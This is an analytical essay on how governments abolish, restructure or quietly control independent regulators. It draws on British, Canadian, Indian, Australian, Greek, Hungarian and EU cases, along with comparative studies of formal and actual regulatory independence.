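Labour returned to office in July 2024 and began to close arm's-length bodies the following spring. In March 2025 Starmer's government announced that the Financial Conduct Authority would absorb most of the work of the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees payment networks such as cards and bank transfers. Ministers said this would simplify regulation for business. The same month, Starmer said he was scrapping NHS England, which ran the health service in England, and moving its work into the health ministry. VOV World reported that the aim was to save hundreds of millions of pounds.

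A review of every arm's-length body followed in April. Civil Service World reported that Pat McFadden, the Cabinet Office minister, asked each ministry to justify its bodies and said he would presume that any without a "compelling justification" should close, merge or return to a ministry. The government also wanted to bring back ministerial scrutiny of bodies with large policy functions. On 21 July it announced that a single, more powerful regulator would replace Ofwat, the water regulator. A minister told Parliament in September that the wider review was still under way, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

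Conservative-led governments set up all three bodies named above. The coalition of 2010 to 2015 created the Payment Systems Regulator and NHS England, and Thatcher's government created Ofwat. Three cases are too few to show that new majorities tend to abolish their rivals' agencies, even if these appear to fit that pattern. Conservatives led every government between 2010 and 2024, so most recent bodies would be theirs in any case. Labour also kept Ofwat throughout its previous thirteen years in office, and plans to give Ofwat's successor more power over water companies. McFadden's review also covered bodies that Labour had created.

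Labour's reasons in 2025 were close to the coalition's in 2010. Ministers in both governments presumed that a function should return to elected politicians unless someone could justify its independence. Two governments from opposite sides made this argument soon after taking office, which suggests that being in government leads politicians to dislike unelected bodies. This fits Greasley and Hanretty's finding that a government's distance from an agency's founders makes little difference to whether it abolishes the agency. Such a dislike is a different threat from the one Moe and Caldwell described.

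Starmer did make the argument partly partisan when he complained that the previous government "hid behind regulators". Clark, a columnist for the *Spectator*, replied that Labour had done the same, citing the Sentencing Council, which Labour created in the last months of Gordon Brown's government. Boylan's theory would predict this timing, since Brown's party was about to lose office. Fifteen years later, in 2025, the council's guidance on offenders' ethnicity became a problem for Starmer's government.

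Specialists on public bodies doubt that closures achieve what ministers want. Gill argued in *Not another bonfire of the quangos…* that earlier rounds of closures had saved little money, and that ministers had not felt more powerful for managing more of the detail themselves. Dalton, Amos and Gill (2023) recommended in *How to abolish a public body* that ministers prepare a business case before deciding to abolish a body. Governments that followed this advice would probably close fewer bodies, whichever party had founded them.

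Ministries have no protection against a prime minister who wants to reorganise them. In the most recent reorganisation, Burnham's government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) after Labour changed its leader between elections. The Conservatives had created the department in 2023, and it had survived Labour's election victory the following year. Science policy is moving to the business ministry, and Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* reported that several ministries, including the Cabinet Office, would share responsibility for AI. Computer Weekly reported that members of the House of Lords asked in a debate who would now be responsible for regulating AI, and worried about losing momentum on AI safety during the move.

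## How ministers control a regulator without abolishing it

A regulator can stay open and still lose its independence. Ministers can change who runs it, how much it may spend, what it must take into account and which decisions it makes, and studies of agency termination would still count it as surviving. Some of these changes need less agreement than an Act of Parliament, so even a government without a reliable majority can make them.

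The table covers Britain. Its main examples are Ofgem and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers and acts against firms that restrict competition.

| Method | Who must agree | How long it takes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the head | The minister, and also the head if there are no legal grounds for dismissal | Days, if the head agrees to go | Protection from dismissal |
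| Appoint allies | The minister | Several years for most of a board | Terms that end at different times |
| Cut the budget | The Treasury, and Parliament in its vote on spending | Usually until the next budget round | Income from industry fees |
| Issue strategic directions | The minister, and for Ofgem both houses of Parliament | Months or years | The regulator keeps the final decision |
| Move powers to a ministry | Usually a majority in Parliament | Weeks to more than a year | Resistance from members of parliament |
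| Rewrite reporting duties | Parliament if the duties are in an Act, otherwise the ministry | Months | Reports can also expose ministers |

### Formal and actual independence

In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) examined whether legal rules restrain ministers in practice. They collected the dates of office of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators, in the same seventeen countries and seven sectors that Gilardi studied.

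Each regulator's score for actual independence combines two figures. One is its turnover rate, which is 1 divided by the average number of years its chief executives stayed. The other is the share of changes of government that were followed by a change of chief executive within six months. The score is 1 minus the average of the two figures after they are put on a common scale, so a higher score means more independence. The average score is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.82.

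Formal independence has a modest effect. In a model that also includes the rule of law and the number of veto players, raising a regulator's formal independence by one standard deviation (0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1) raises its actual independence by about 0.23. The same increase also cuts the share of government changes that bring a new chief executive by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 9%. A one-standard-deviation difference in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and Britain, affects actual independence more than twice as much.

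Formal and actual independence are almost unrelated before controlling for other variables, with a correlation of 0.03. One likely reason is that some countries with a weaker rule of law, such as Italy, give their regulators strong protection on paper. The effect also becomes less certain if the six-month window is extended to nine or twelve months.

The averages suggest that new governments don't usually purge regulators. Chief executives stayed for about five years, so roughly one in ten would leave in any six months regardless of politics. In the six months after a change of government, 9% left. But regulators varied widely, and at one of them about two-thirds of changes of government brought a new head.

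Gilardi found that regulators had more formal independence in countries with fewer veto players, but Hanretty and Koop found that, under the same legal rules, regulators in those countries had less independence in practice. By Gilardi's estimates, having fewer veto players gives a British utility regulator a formal independence score about 0.26 higher than a Swiss one. In Hanretty and Koop's model, the stronger rules would add about 0.27 to the British regulator's actual independence, but having fewer veto players would subtract about 0.57. This calculation is rough because the two studies scored legal rules differently, but it supports the idea that Westminster governments can grant regulators more formal independence because they give up less by doing so.

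A low turnover rate could also mean that chief executives kept their jobs by doing what ministers wanted. Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 who had served for twelve years or more and found little sign of this. One was Gordon Borrie, who ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, many of them under Conservative governments, and later joined the House of Lords as a Labour member. Their finding does not rule out smaller concessions by people who served ordinary terms.

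### Replacing the head

European ministers have seldom used formal dismissal. Among the regulators Thatcher studied, between 13% and 17% in each country resigned before their terms ended, often for personal or professional reasons. Hanretty and Koop found that the most common political method of removal was to let a term expire without renewing it. Labour won power in 1997 but waited until 2000 to replace the head of the Office of Fair Trading, whom the Conservatives had appointed. Some observers told the *Financial Times* that he had refused politically inspired demands for inquiries.

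Some legal protections do little to stop a government from removing the head of a regulator. In November 2007, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission found that the Chalk River reactor, a major source of medical isotopes, lacked an emergency power connection to its cooling pumps that its licence required. The reactor stayed shut and hospitals ran short of isotopes. In December, Parliament passed an emergency law that let the reactor run for 120 days despite the licence conditions. On 15 January 2008, the night before the commission's president, Linda Keen, was due to testify to a parliamentary committee, the cabinet removed her from the presidency.

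Canadian law let the cabinet remove a member of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission only for cause, but it did not protect the post of president in the same way. In 2008 the cabinet therefore ended Linda Keen's presidency and left her as an ordinary member. Gary Lunn, the natural resources minister, said she had failed to show leadership during a shortage of medical isotopes. The Federal Court upheld the decision in 2009, ruling that she had held the presidency at the government's pleasure. Michael Binder, a senior civil servant, replaced her and led the commission for ten years. The governing Conservatives had a minority in the House of Commons, so they had needed opposition support to pass the emergency law that restarted the reactor producing the isotopes, but the cabinet could remove Keen as president on its own.

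India's telecoms regulator had much stronger protection. Under its founding Act of 1997, the government could remove a member for misconduct only if the Supreme Court had held an inquiry and recommended removal. The regulator had clashed with the telecoms ministry, including in court, over licences and tariffs. On 24 January 2000, while Parliament was not sitting, the cabinet issued an ordinance, a temporary law that lapses unless Parliament approves it. The ordinance rewrote the Act and ended the terms of the chairman, former judge S. S. Sodhi, and all the other members.

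India's government changed the law to end the terms of all the regulator's members at once, which the rule against dismissal did not prevent. The government said the changes would clarify the regulator's role and separate regulation from settling disputes, which moved to a new tribunal. Parliament approved the changes within about two months. The new chairman was a former head of the State Bank of India. The government now had to ask for the regulator's advice before issuing new licences, though it did not have to follow it. But the amended law also dropped the Supreme Court inquiry into alleged misconduct, leaving accused members with only a right to be heard.

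In Britain, the minister can dismiss the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) only for incapacity or misbehaviour. Ministers did not use this power when the chair changed in January 2025. On 21 January, the UK government announced in *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025) that Marcus Bokkerink, chair since 2022, would step down and that Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business, would replace him as interim chair. The next day, ministers told Parliament in *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025) that the business secretary had accepted Bokkerink's resignation.

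Ministers said openly that they wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor (finance minister), said Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), had recognised that he should "make way for somebody who does share the mission", according to Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025). Civil Service World's *Ministers oust CMA chair* treated his departure as a removal. Eight days before it was announced, the CMA had written to the government that it was "fully supportive" of the focus on growth, according to the law firm Willkie.

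Gurr, who replaced a chair Labour did not want, became permanent chair of the CMA on 27 February 2026 for a five-year term. *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, reported that a House of Commons committee had endorsed him despite reservations about the appointment and concerns about the CMA's approach to enforcement. By then he had been running the board for more than a year. If he serves his full term, he will still be chair after the next general election, and his legal protection from dismissal may make it hard for a new government to remove him.

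Hanretty and Koop's measure would have missed this case. Labour took office on 5 July 2024, and the change came about two weeks after the six-month window closed. It was also a change of chair, and the chief executive, Sarah Cardell, stayed.

The 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* let American presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Canadian cabinet could already remove the president of its nuclear regulator from that post without cause, but Canada's Parliament, unlike Congress, could end that power by changing an ordinary law.

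### Filling vacancies with allies

A minister who cannot dismiss a regulator can wait for vacancies. If a seven-member board has seven-year terms and one term ends each year, a new government can appoint a majority in four years. On a five-member board with five-year terms, it can do so in three years. Renewals and early resignations change the timing, but fixed terms protect a board's policy views for only part of a parliamentary term. In some countries other bodies must approve the appointments, and a coalition partner may demand a share of the posts.

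Governments may also value these posts more when the law denies them other forms of control. Ennser-Jedenastik's *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016) covers about 700 appointments to more than 100 regulators in sixteen Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. He counted appointees as having party ties if, for example, they had held party office, stood for election, worked for a party politician or joined a party. He checked whether their party was in government when they were appointed.

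Among the fifth of appointees whose agencies had the least formal independence, 14% had ties to a governing party, compared with 35% among the fifth at the most independent agencies. In a model that compares otherwise similar appointments, the probability of such ties is 3% at the least independent agency and 26% to 28% at the most independent. The odds of having party ties were almost three times as high for chief executives as for other board members and deputies. This fits the idea that politicians care most about party ties in posts that carry the most power and are hardest to direct.

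The link is weaker in Ennser-Jedenastik's *Credibility vs. Control*, which covers about 300 chief executives at 100 regulators in the same countries from 2000 to 2013. Governing parties' allies held 20% of the top posts at agencies with little formal independence, 29% at those in the middle and 23% at the most independent, but these differences were not statistically significant. The two studies cover different posts and years, and this comparison does not adjust for country. Countries differ widely, from 50% of appointees in Austria to 12% in Britain and none in Ireland in the larger study.

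*Credibility vs. Control* also shows why a party might want its allies in an independent agency. Chief executives with ties to an opposition party were 54% more likely to lose their posts in a given period than those with no party ties. The extra risk was mostly in the first few years and in less independent agencies. At an agency with average independence, their risk was 3.8 times the normal risk after one year and 1.7 times after three. Strong legal protection removed the extra risk. These estimates rest on few people, since only 25 of the chief executives still in post after two years had opposition ties.

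These results suggest a version of Moe's theory in which appointments matter as much as rules. A government that expects to lose can appoint an ally and give the post strong protection, so that the ally stays after the government leaves. Formal independence then helps the party that made the last appointment, and is a weaker sign that the regulator is free from party politics. The evidence is only suggestive, because neither study examined whether governments made more partisan appointments when they expected defeat.

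A measure of party ties also misses allies who have never joined a party. Britain's figure is low, but ministers can still choose people who share their approach. Ministers defended Gurr's appointment to the CMA by pointing to growth and his experience in technology. The measure also counts party members who would have been good candidates anyway.

### Cutting the budget

A government can weaken a regulator by giving it too little money to investigate large companies, usually without changing its legal duties. A cut may take a full budget year or longer to have much effect, because the regulator has to reduce its staff or drop cases. Ofgem has some protection because it recovers its costs from the companies it licenses, while the Competition and Markets Authority depends mainly on the Treasury.

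French and Spanish governments went further and changed who controlled the regulator's budget. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National De-delegation in Multi-Level Settings*, compared what five governments did to their telecoms and electricity regulators between 2000 and 2020. In the early 2000s, France dropped plans to give its telecoms regulator other income, leaving it dependent on the state for all its funding. When Spain merged several regulators in 2013, it required state approval for the new body's budget. Their tables show no later reversal of either change, although EU law came to require that these regulators have separate budgets and enough money and staff.

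Measures of formal independence barely capture ministers' control over a regulator's budget. In Hanretty and Koop's revised index, the questions on the source of funding and on who controls the budget have weights of 0.13 and 0.16, compared with 1.52 for the question on whether the head may hold other public offices. A regulator could therefore lose control of its budget and keep almost the same score.

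Budget pressure can also drive out a regulator's head. Steen Gade, the director of Denmark's environment agency, resigned two years after a centre-right government took office, believing that it wanted to deprive environmental work of funds. An outsider reading the record would see a resignation but not the budget pressure behind it.

### Issuing strategic directions

Ministers can tell a regulator what to prioritise and leave individual decisions to its board. For Ofgem, the formal tool is the strategy and policy statement, which ministers must consult on and both houses of Parliament must approve. Parliament created the power in 2013, but ministers did not use it until 2024, which suggests that the process is slow or that they had easier ways to make their views known. Even with a statement in force, Ofgem can decide a case against the minister's wishes.

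Informal pressure is quicker than a new law or a formal direction, and ministers needed neither to get changes at the CMA. The latest change followed a meeting between ministers and leading regulators about growth, and the CMA had already responded with its letter and a new council to advise it on growth and investment. But the CMA still had to apply competition law as Parliament had written it, and companies could challenge its decisions in court.

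A detailed law can limit a regulator's discretion more than any ministerial statement. Germany legislated in such detail on the tariffs and conditions for using energy networks that its regulator had little left to decide. German courts and most legal scholars accepted this, and the regulator did not fight it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, pressed for a change in the law and took the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The detail gave German politicians control over a formally independent agency, whereas Moe saw detailed laws as protection against politicians.

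### Moving powers back to a ministry

Rangoni and Thatcher found that governments in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain all took powers back from regulators or tried to. Most needed only a simple parliamentary majority, and some used decrees.

The first was rising prices. Household electricity prices rose by a third on average in Europe after markets opened in 2008, and voters tended to blame governments. In 2002 Italy blocked an increase that the regulator's formula would have produced automatically. In 2018 Britain's Parliament passed a law capping energy bills for 11 million customers. Rangoni and Thatcher count the cap as a loss of power for Ofgem, but Ofgem calculates its level, so it mainly lost the choice of whether to have a cap.

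Governments also wanted to protect large national companies. France weakened its regulator's control over the tariffs of France Télécom, which was then about 40% state-owned. Telecoms prices were falling, so customer anger cannot explain the change. Germany exempted Deutsche Telekom's new broadband network from rules on access for competitors, in return for investment. In both cases the regulator's duty to promote competition conflicted with the government's interest in the company.

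Ministers' third reason was to regain discretion over decisions they had given away. Spain's government took back exclusive powers over telecoms companies' obligations in 2012, then used the merger of its regulators to end the terms of two of the previous government's appointees. Much as in India, changing the organisation bypassed the protection of individual posts. Governments led by both of Spain's main parties curbed its regulators during these years, so a change of party was not necessary.

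Many of these changes did not last. Rangoni and Thatcher list fourteen that had limited effect. Governments abandoned three proposals, designed four changes to be temporary and reversed seven. Spain returned tariff-setting powers to its energy regulator in 2019, about two decades after taking them away and after four years of legal pressure from the European Commission. Italy took only a few weeks in 2012 to undo a decree that had weakened its telecoms regulator.

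Rangoni and Thatcher conclude that regulators gained more than they lost overall, because governments also gave them new tasks, often to comply with EU law. This is a reasonable count of legal powers, but it gives equal weight to different kinds of gains and losses. A regulator that gains responsibility for open internet rules and loses control of its budget has more work and less independence. Spain's government also kept some of the powers it had taken, including control over operators' registration and phone numbers.

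Britain fits the general pattern least well. It rarely took powers back from regulators, and its decisions to extend their powers came more from domestic politics than from European requirements. A plan to return media powers from Ofcom, the communications regulator, to a minister failed because both Conservative and opposition members of parliament resisted it. Parliament can constrain ministers this way in a Westminster system, but only if the government's own supporters are willing to rebel.

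Some governments overrule a single decision and leave the regulator's powers as they were. In December 2006 Portugal's Socialist government issued a decree that limited a rise in electricity network charges to 6%, when the energy regulator had proposed up to 16%. The regulator's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, resigned in protest the same day. Ennser-Jedenastik reports that the government dismissed him at once to stop him from appearing before a parliamentary committee. Two weeks later it appointed an economics professor who had been a junior minister in earlier Socialist governments to replace him. The share price of the partly state-owned electricity company rose by 2.4% after the resignation. The government did not have to change the regulator's founding law to do any of this.

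### Rewriting reporting duties

Reporting duties are the mildest of these controls. A ministry can ask for more frequent reports, new performance figures or evidence that the regulator has followed government priorities. Parliament must amend an Act to change the duties it sets out, but a ministry can often add requirements through its administrative agreement with the regulator. Reporting takes staff away from other tasks, and a regulator may avoid decisions it expects to have to justify to a minister. Greasley and Hanretty, citing Anthony Bertelli's work on British reporting rules, thought that such adjustments might make abolition unnecessary.

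Ministers may defend new reporting duties as a way to improve a regulator's work. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) tested this on competition authorities in 30 OECD countries. Authorities with more formal independence did better work, but formal accountability to politicians made no clear difference. Because the study compares countries, it cannot show how adding a reporting duty would affect an existing regulator.

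Reports to parliament can also protect a regulator by letting it tell the opposition and the public that ministers are pressuring it. Keen in Canada and Vasconcelos in Portugal both lost their posts before they could testify to parliamentary committees. A minister who wants to control a regulator quietly therefore has a reason to ask for more reports to the ministry and fewer to parliament.

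## What stops a new majority from undoing a regulator

A new government can often replace a regulator's head or restrict its budget on its own authority. To abolish the regulator or rewrite its founding law, it needs parliamentary votes, and in many countries some of those votes belong to people who prefer the existing law. They may be members of a second chamber, a coalition partner or the opposition. European law and company licences also give people outside the national parliament a say. Governments have found ways around all these barriers, though some took much longer than others.

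### Second chambers

An Australian government needs a majority only in the House of Representatives to take office, but its bills must also pass the Senate. Voters choose senators by proportional representation, and usually only half of them at a time, so governments seldom control the Senate. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition won the September 2013 election, but Labor and the Greens had a Senate majority until the following July.

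Abbott wanted to end Labor's carbon price and close the bodies Labor had created alongside it. The Climate Commission, which informed the public about climate science, was not established by an Act of Parliament. The government closed it the day after Abbott took office, according to UPI's *Australia abolishes climate change commission* (2013). AFP's *New Australian PM abolishes climate watchdog* (2013) reported that ministers thought an independent body unnecessary and gave its work to the environment department. Two other bodies were established by statute, so the government needed the Senate's agreement to close them.

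| Body | Task | Legal basis | Outcome by June 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Commission | Informing the public about climate science | Ministers' decision | Closed on 19 September 2013 |
| Climate Change Authority | Advising on emissions targets and climate law | Act of 2011 | Senate rejected abolition in March 2014 |
| Clean Energy Finance Corporation | Investing a $10 billion public fund in clean energy | Act of 2012 | Senate rejected abolition in December 2013 and June 2014 |

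The bill on the Climate Change Authority would have repealed its founding Act and made the minister responsible for continuing some of its tasks, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 25 2013–14*. The authority was tiny, with a budget of $6.3 million in 2012–13, according to the Parliament of Australia.

Labor and the Greens also used their control of the Senate's timetable to split the government's package of 11 repeal bills (RenewEconomy, *Carbon war heats up, with separate battles for CEFC and CCA*, 2013). A senator could then vote against the carbon price and still vote to keep the fund.

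The Senate's second rejection of the fund's abolition, by 35 votes to 28, gave Abbott grounds to dissolve both chambers and call an election for every seat, according to RenewEconomy's *CEFC repeal bill rejected*. He never did. Dyson reported in *Energy funder gets stay of execution* that Abbott's treasurer argued the coalition had campaigned on abolishing both the carbon price and the fund. The new Senate repealed the carbon price in July 2014, but the fund outlasted Abbott's government.

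None of the three bodies was a regulator, but they are unusually easy to compare because one government tried to close all three within a few months and for much the same reasons. Only the body without a statute closed. The fund had powerful supporters, and by June 2014 its own $700 million had attracted more than $1.8 billion from co-investors (Clean Energy Finance Corporation, 2014). But the small advisory authority survived the same Senate with no investors to defend it.

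The fund also kept working as its founders intended. Its chair, Jillian Broadbent, told senators that it would keep investing as before even though the government did not support it, according to Banking Day's *CEFC survives for now*.

A second chamber protects an agency only while the agency's supporters control that chamber. Bruce Ackerman's *The New Separation of Powers* (2000) uses Japan as an example. Japan's upper house can block a bill unless two-thirds of the lower house votes to override the veto. That power had little effect between 1955 and 1989, when the Liberal Democratic Party had large majorities in both houses. The opposition then won the upper house and blocked important government bills. But the lower house can pass a budget alone, so a Japanese government that could not abolish a regulator might still be able to deprive it of funds.

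Britain's House of Lords is weaker still, since it can delay most bills for only about a year. Australia's Senate has not reliably protected regulators either. The building commission was also established by statute, but Labor closed it within nine months of its 2022 victory because by then the party could find the votes in the Senate.

### Coalition partners

A coalition partner can stop a repeal earlier than a second chamber can, because the cabinet normally has to approve a bill before parliament sees it. When a partner blocks a plan in private, no bill fails in parliament, so records of failed bills probably understate how often partners protect agencies.

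A smaller party's threat to withdraw its support can be serious. Spain's Socialist prime minister, Felipe González, depended on a Catalan nationalist party after his last election victory. When scandals damaged his government, the Catalans withdrew their support and rejected his 1996 budget. Spanish law did not oblige him to resign, but he called an early election and lost. A prime minister in that position has good reason to avoid a conflict over an agency his partner cares about.

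Coalition partners can also protect an agency by staying in office when other parties leave. In 1982 Germany's Free Democrats left a coalition with the Social Democrats and joined the Christian Democrats to make Helmut Kohl chancellor. The chancellor and the leading party changed, but the Free Democrats served in both governments and could defend any agency they valued. Gilardi's measure of replacement risk reflects this, because a government's partisan make-up changes less when some of its parties stay.

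Coalition partners do not always protect a regulator. A small party has to choose what to fight for, and it may give up a regulator in exchange for something its voters notice more. The Liberal Democrats joined the Conservatives in the British review of 901 public bodies in 2010. A prime minister may also be able to find a new partner, as Konstant argued. If every party in the government loses office at once, none is left in government to object, which may explain why complete changes of coalition brought more reorganisation in Lithuania.

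Some constitutions make it harder for a junior partner to bring down a government. In Germany, parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor at the same time, so a junior partner must first agree on a replacement with the opposition. Ackerman credits this rule, together with a 5% threshold for entering parliament, with giving German governments an average life of 3.6 years. The partner keeps its power over legislation, though, because the chancellor still needs a majority for each bill.

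### Constitutions and special majorities

A constitution can require that the government win over some of its opponents before it changes an agency or appoints its members. Greece's constitution does this for several authorities, including one that protects the privacy of communications and one that oversees broadcasting. A cross-party conference of parliament's leading members elects both authorities' members by a three-fifths majority.

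On 28 September 2023 the conference voted on new members for the two authorities. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Athens Bar Association against Greece* (2025), the government's candidates received 16 votes from a conference of 27. The three-fifths threshold came to 16.2 votes, but it had been rounded down to 16, so the appointments went ahead. The opposition thought the candidates needed 17.

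*New board in the National Council of Radio and Television* (Oikonomou, 2023) reports that the conference had gained its twenty-seventh member only a few days earlier, and that its members had learned the candidates' names two days before the vote. With 26 members, three-fifths would have been 15.6, so 16 votes would have been enough without rounding down.

The privacy authority was then preparing to fine the Greek intelligence service for obstructing its investigation of phone surveillance, according to OCCRP's *Greek Supreme Court Chief Prosecutor Exonerates Intel Service of Spyware Attack*. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that the government wanted to stop the fine.

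A special-majority rule protects a regulator only as far as the courts enforce it. The Athens Bar Association asked Greece's highest administrative court, the Council of State, to annul the appointments. In 2024 the court rejected the case on the ground that the association had no standing, and did not decide whether 16 votes were enough. The association took its complaint to the European Court of Human Rights. Nikos Alivizatos, a constitutional lawyer, said at the association's press conference that he expected a ruling during 2026, according to Greek Reporter's *Athens Bar Weighs European Court Appeal Over Greece’s Wiretapping Case Archiving* (2026).

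The constitution gave better protection against a change in the privacy authority's powers. A 2021 law barred the authority from telling people that the state had put them under surveillance. Nikos Androulakis, an opposition leader, discovered in 2022 that the intelligence service had tapped his phone, and the authority refused his request for the file because of that law. On 5 April 2024 the Council of State held that the law violated the constitution and European law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Deems Surveillance Powers Unconstitutional* (2024).

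Androulakis won the case but still did not get an explanation. The court found the law that removed the privacy authority's power unconstitutional, and required the authority, whose board had changed in the disputed vote, to tell him why the service had watched him. But the court could not make sure that the authority used its power. In May 2026, Greek Reporter said, he was still pursuing the Greek state in Strasbourg for failing to carry out the judgment.

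A regulator with constitutional status can also lack resources. Oikonomou, who wrote from inside the broadcasting authority, reported that it was understaffed, that its budget was part of a government department's, and that it could not invite bids for licences until ministers had issued their own decisions.

Hungary relied more heavily on special majorities. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and used them to adopt a new constitution. It put many institutions under laws that only a two-thirds vote could change, and it gave some office-holders long terms, such as nine years for the head of the data protection authority. These measures closely match Moe's advice to a party that fears defeat. Parliament has 199 seats, and The Balkan Forum (2026) notes that governing takes 100 and changing the constitution takes 133. A successor with 120 seats would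 have had to govern alongside Fidesz's appointees.

The plan depended on no rival winning 133 seats, but the Tisza party reached that number in April 2026. Its leader, Péter Magyar, called on President Tamás Sulyok to resign, although Sulyok's term runs until 2029. Magyar also demanded the resignations of the constitutional judges linked to Fidesz, Hungary's top judge, its chief prosecutor and the heads of the audit office and the competition authority, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*. Sulyok said he would consider resigning. Magyar said that if Sulyok refused, the new government would change the constitution to remove him and Orbán's other appointees (Euronews 2026).

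Magyar made these demands before he took office, while promising to restore the rule of law without unlawful measures, according to bne IntelliNews' *Peter Magyar calls on president to step down* (2026). His two-thirds majority gave him a lawful way to achieve almost all of them. Fidesz had used a majority of that size to entrench its appointees, and its opponents could now use theirs to remove them.

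How much a two-thirds rule protects a regulator depends on the electoral system. In 2024 Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons with about a third of the vote, only 23 seats short of two-thirds. The more basic problem in Britain is that an ordinary majority can get round any special majority that Parliament writes into an Act. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 normally allowed an early election only if two-thirds of the Commons voted for one. In 2019 Boris Johnson's government failed three times to reach that number, then set the election date through a short Act passed by simple majority.

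### Ackerman's case for checked parliaments

Ackerman thinks parliamentary government can work well with independent bodies if the constitution, and not just a statute, protects them. In what he calls constrained parliamentarianism, a prime minister and cabinet stay in office as long as an elected chamber supports them, but a written constitution, a constitutional court and other independent institutions limit what that chamber can do. His examples include Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Canada and South Africa.

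Ackerman prefers the parliamentary arrangement to the American system partly because of how each affects officials. He argues that American officials look for political allies to protect their agencies because they answer to a president and a Congress that may be at odds. In his account, American laws are also hard to change once passed, which makes agencies durable but gives the winning side a reason to fill a new agency with people committed to its goals. A parliamentary official serves one government at a time and expects to serve its opponents later, so a reputation for neutral competence is the best protection. Ackerman cites Moe and Caldwell in support.

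His most detailed proposal is an "integrity branch" to investigate corruption. Its members would have high salaries that parliament could not cut, and their career paths would ensure that they never worked under someone they had investigated. The constitution would guarantee the branch a minimum share of government revenue, because politicians who feared exposure might otherwise reduce it to a few well-paid staff. This would prevent ministers from using budget cuts, one of the simplest ways to weaken an agency without abolishing it.

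Ackerman says much less about regulators than about anti-corruption bodies. He wants a "regulatory branch" that proves its expertise, involves the public and answers to the courts, but he leaves its structure for others to work out. The gap is serious for this subject because parties disagree about energy prices and water companies in a way they don't about corruption, and Ackerman himself thinks elected politicians should decide basic questions of value.

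One of his examples shows why he wanted constitutional protection. He praised Britain's Audit Commission, which checked the spending of local councils and the health service, as a body that Parliament had taken steps to insulate. A later government abolished it through an ordinary Act of Parliament, and it closed in 2015.

He also tried to stop a party from entrenching its preferences after one good election. A constitutional change would have to win several referendums over a number of years, with public money for both sides. Under such a rule, Fidesz could not have rewritten the constitution after its 2010 victory alone.

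Ackerman proposes a design but does not test it. His best evidence that an independent anti-corruption agency can succeed comes from Hong Kong and Singapore, and he acknowledges that both were autocracies during their campaigns and that the agencies reported to the ruler. He also warns that independent bodies need officials who take pride in public service. Where such officials are few, he thinks separation only provides cover for corruption.

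### European law

A national parliament cannot repeal European Union law. A directive can be changed only if the European Commission proposes the change and the European Parliament and enough member governments agree. An EU rule that protects a regulator's independence can therefore bind even a government that is able to amend its own constitution. The EU's Court of Justice has enforced such rules against Hungary and Germany.

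In Hungary, András Jóri became data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. Hungarian law let parliament remove him early only in narrow circumstances, such as long incapacity or a conflict of interest, and only by a two-thirds vote. Fidesz instead ended his term on 31 December 2011 through the transitional provisions of its new constitution, and a new authority replaced his office the next day. The president appointed Attila Péterfalvi, the prime minister's candidate, to head it for nine years.

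In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a country may reorganise its supervisory authority but must still let the incumbent head finish the term. Hungary had argued that EU law protected only the way an authority worked, so a country that reorganised the authority could also change its head. The judges reasoned that if a government could cut a term short whenever it liked, the threat alone might lead a supervisor to comply in advance with what politicians wanted, which they called "prior compliance". They also noted that the new body had essentially the same tasks as the old one and had taken over its files.

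A regulator in the British survival figures may have lasted because it obeyed. The Court's reasoning addresses this problem by considering how the threat of removal affects an official, as well as whether anyone carried it out. The Court thus protected officials' independence from that threat, which counts of abolished agencies do not measure.

The remedy was much weaker than the reasoning. Hungary had argued that it could comply only by dismissing Péterfalvi, Jóri's successor, which would repeat the offence. The judges replied that how a country complies with a ruling is a separate question from whether it broke the law, and that no country can excuse a breach by citing its own constitution. They declared that Hungary had broken EU law and ordered it to pay costs, but did not order Jóri's return. By then he had been out of office for more than two years, and less than six months of his term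 remained.

European pressure came too late to keep him in office, but it made his successor harder to remove. The Commission had complained that the new law gave too many grounds for removing the authority's head, and Hungary amended the law in April 2012, less than three months after the Commission's first letter.

Magyar's government is subject to the same law. The ruling covers data protection authorities, and a 2019 directive limits the grounds on which governments may dismiss the heads of competition authorities. Magyar included the head of Hungary's competition authority on his list of people who should resign. His two-thirds majority lets him change the constitution, but he is still bound by the directive. Other offices on the list, such as the presidency, lack this protection.

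The German case went further because it concerned what a parliament may tell a regulator to do, in this case through a detailed law on energy network tariffs. On 2 September 2021 the Court ruled that EU law requires an energy regulator to be independent of the national legislature as well as the government, according to White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*. EU directives had given the regulator the job of setting the tariffs or the method for calculating them. Agence Europe's *Market liberalisation, Germany condemned by Court of Justice* (2021) reports that the regulator did not have full discretion over this, and that Germany had therefore failed to carry out the directives properly.

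Here too the Court declared a breach and left Germany to repair it. In *ECJ finds lack of independence of German Bundesnetzagentur* (2021), the law firm Chatham Partners expected extensive changes to German energy law. The Bundesnetzagentur (2021) said it would have to change how it worked and would try to limit the legal uncertainty. Parliament changed the law at the end of 2023, five years after the Commission went to court.

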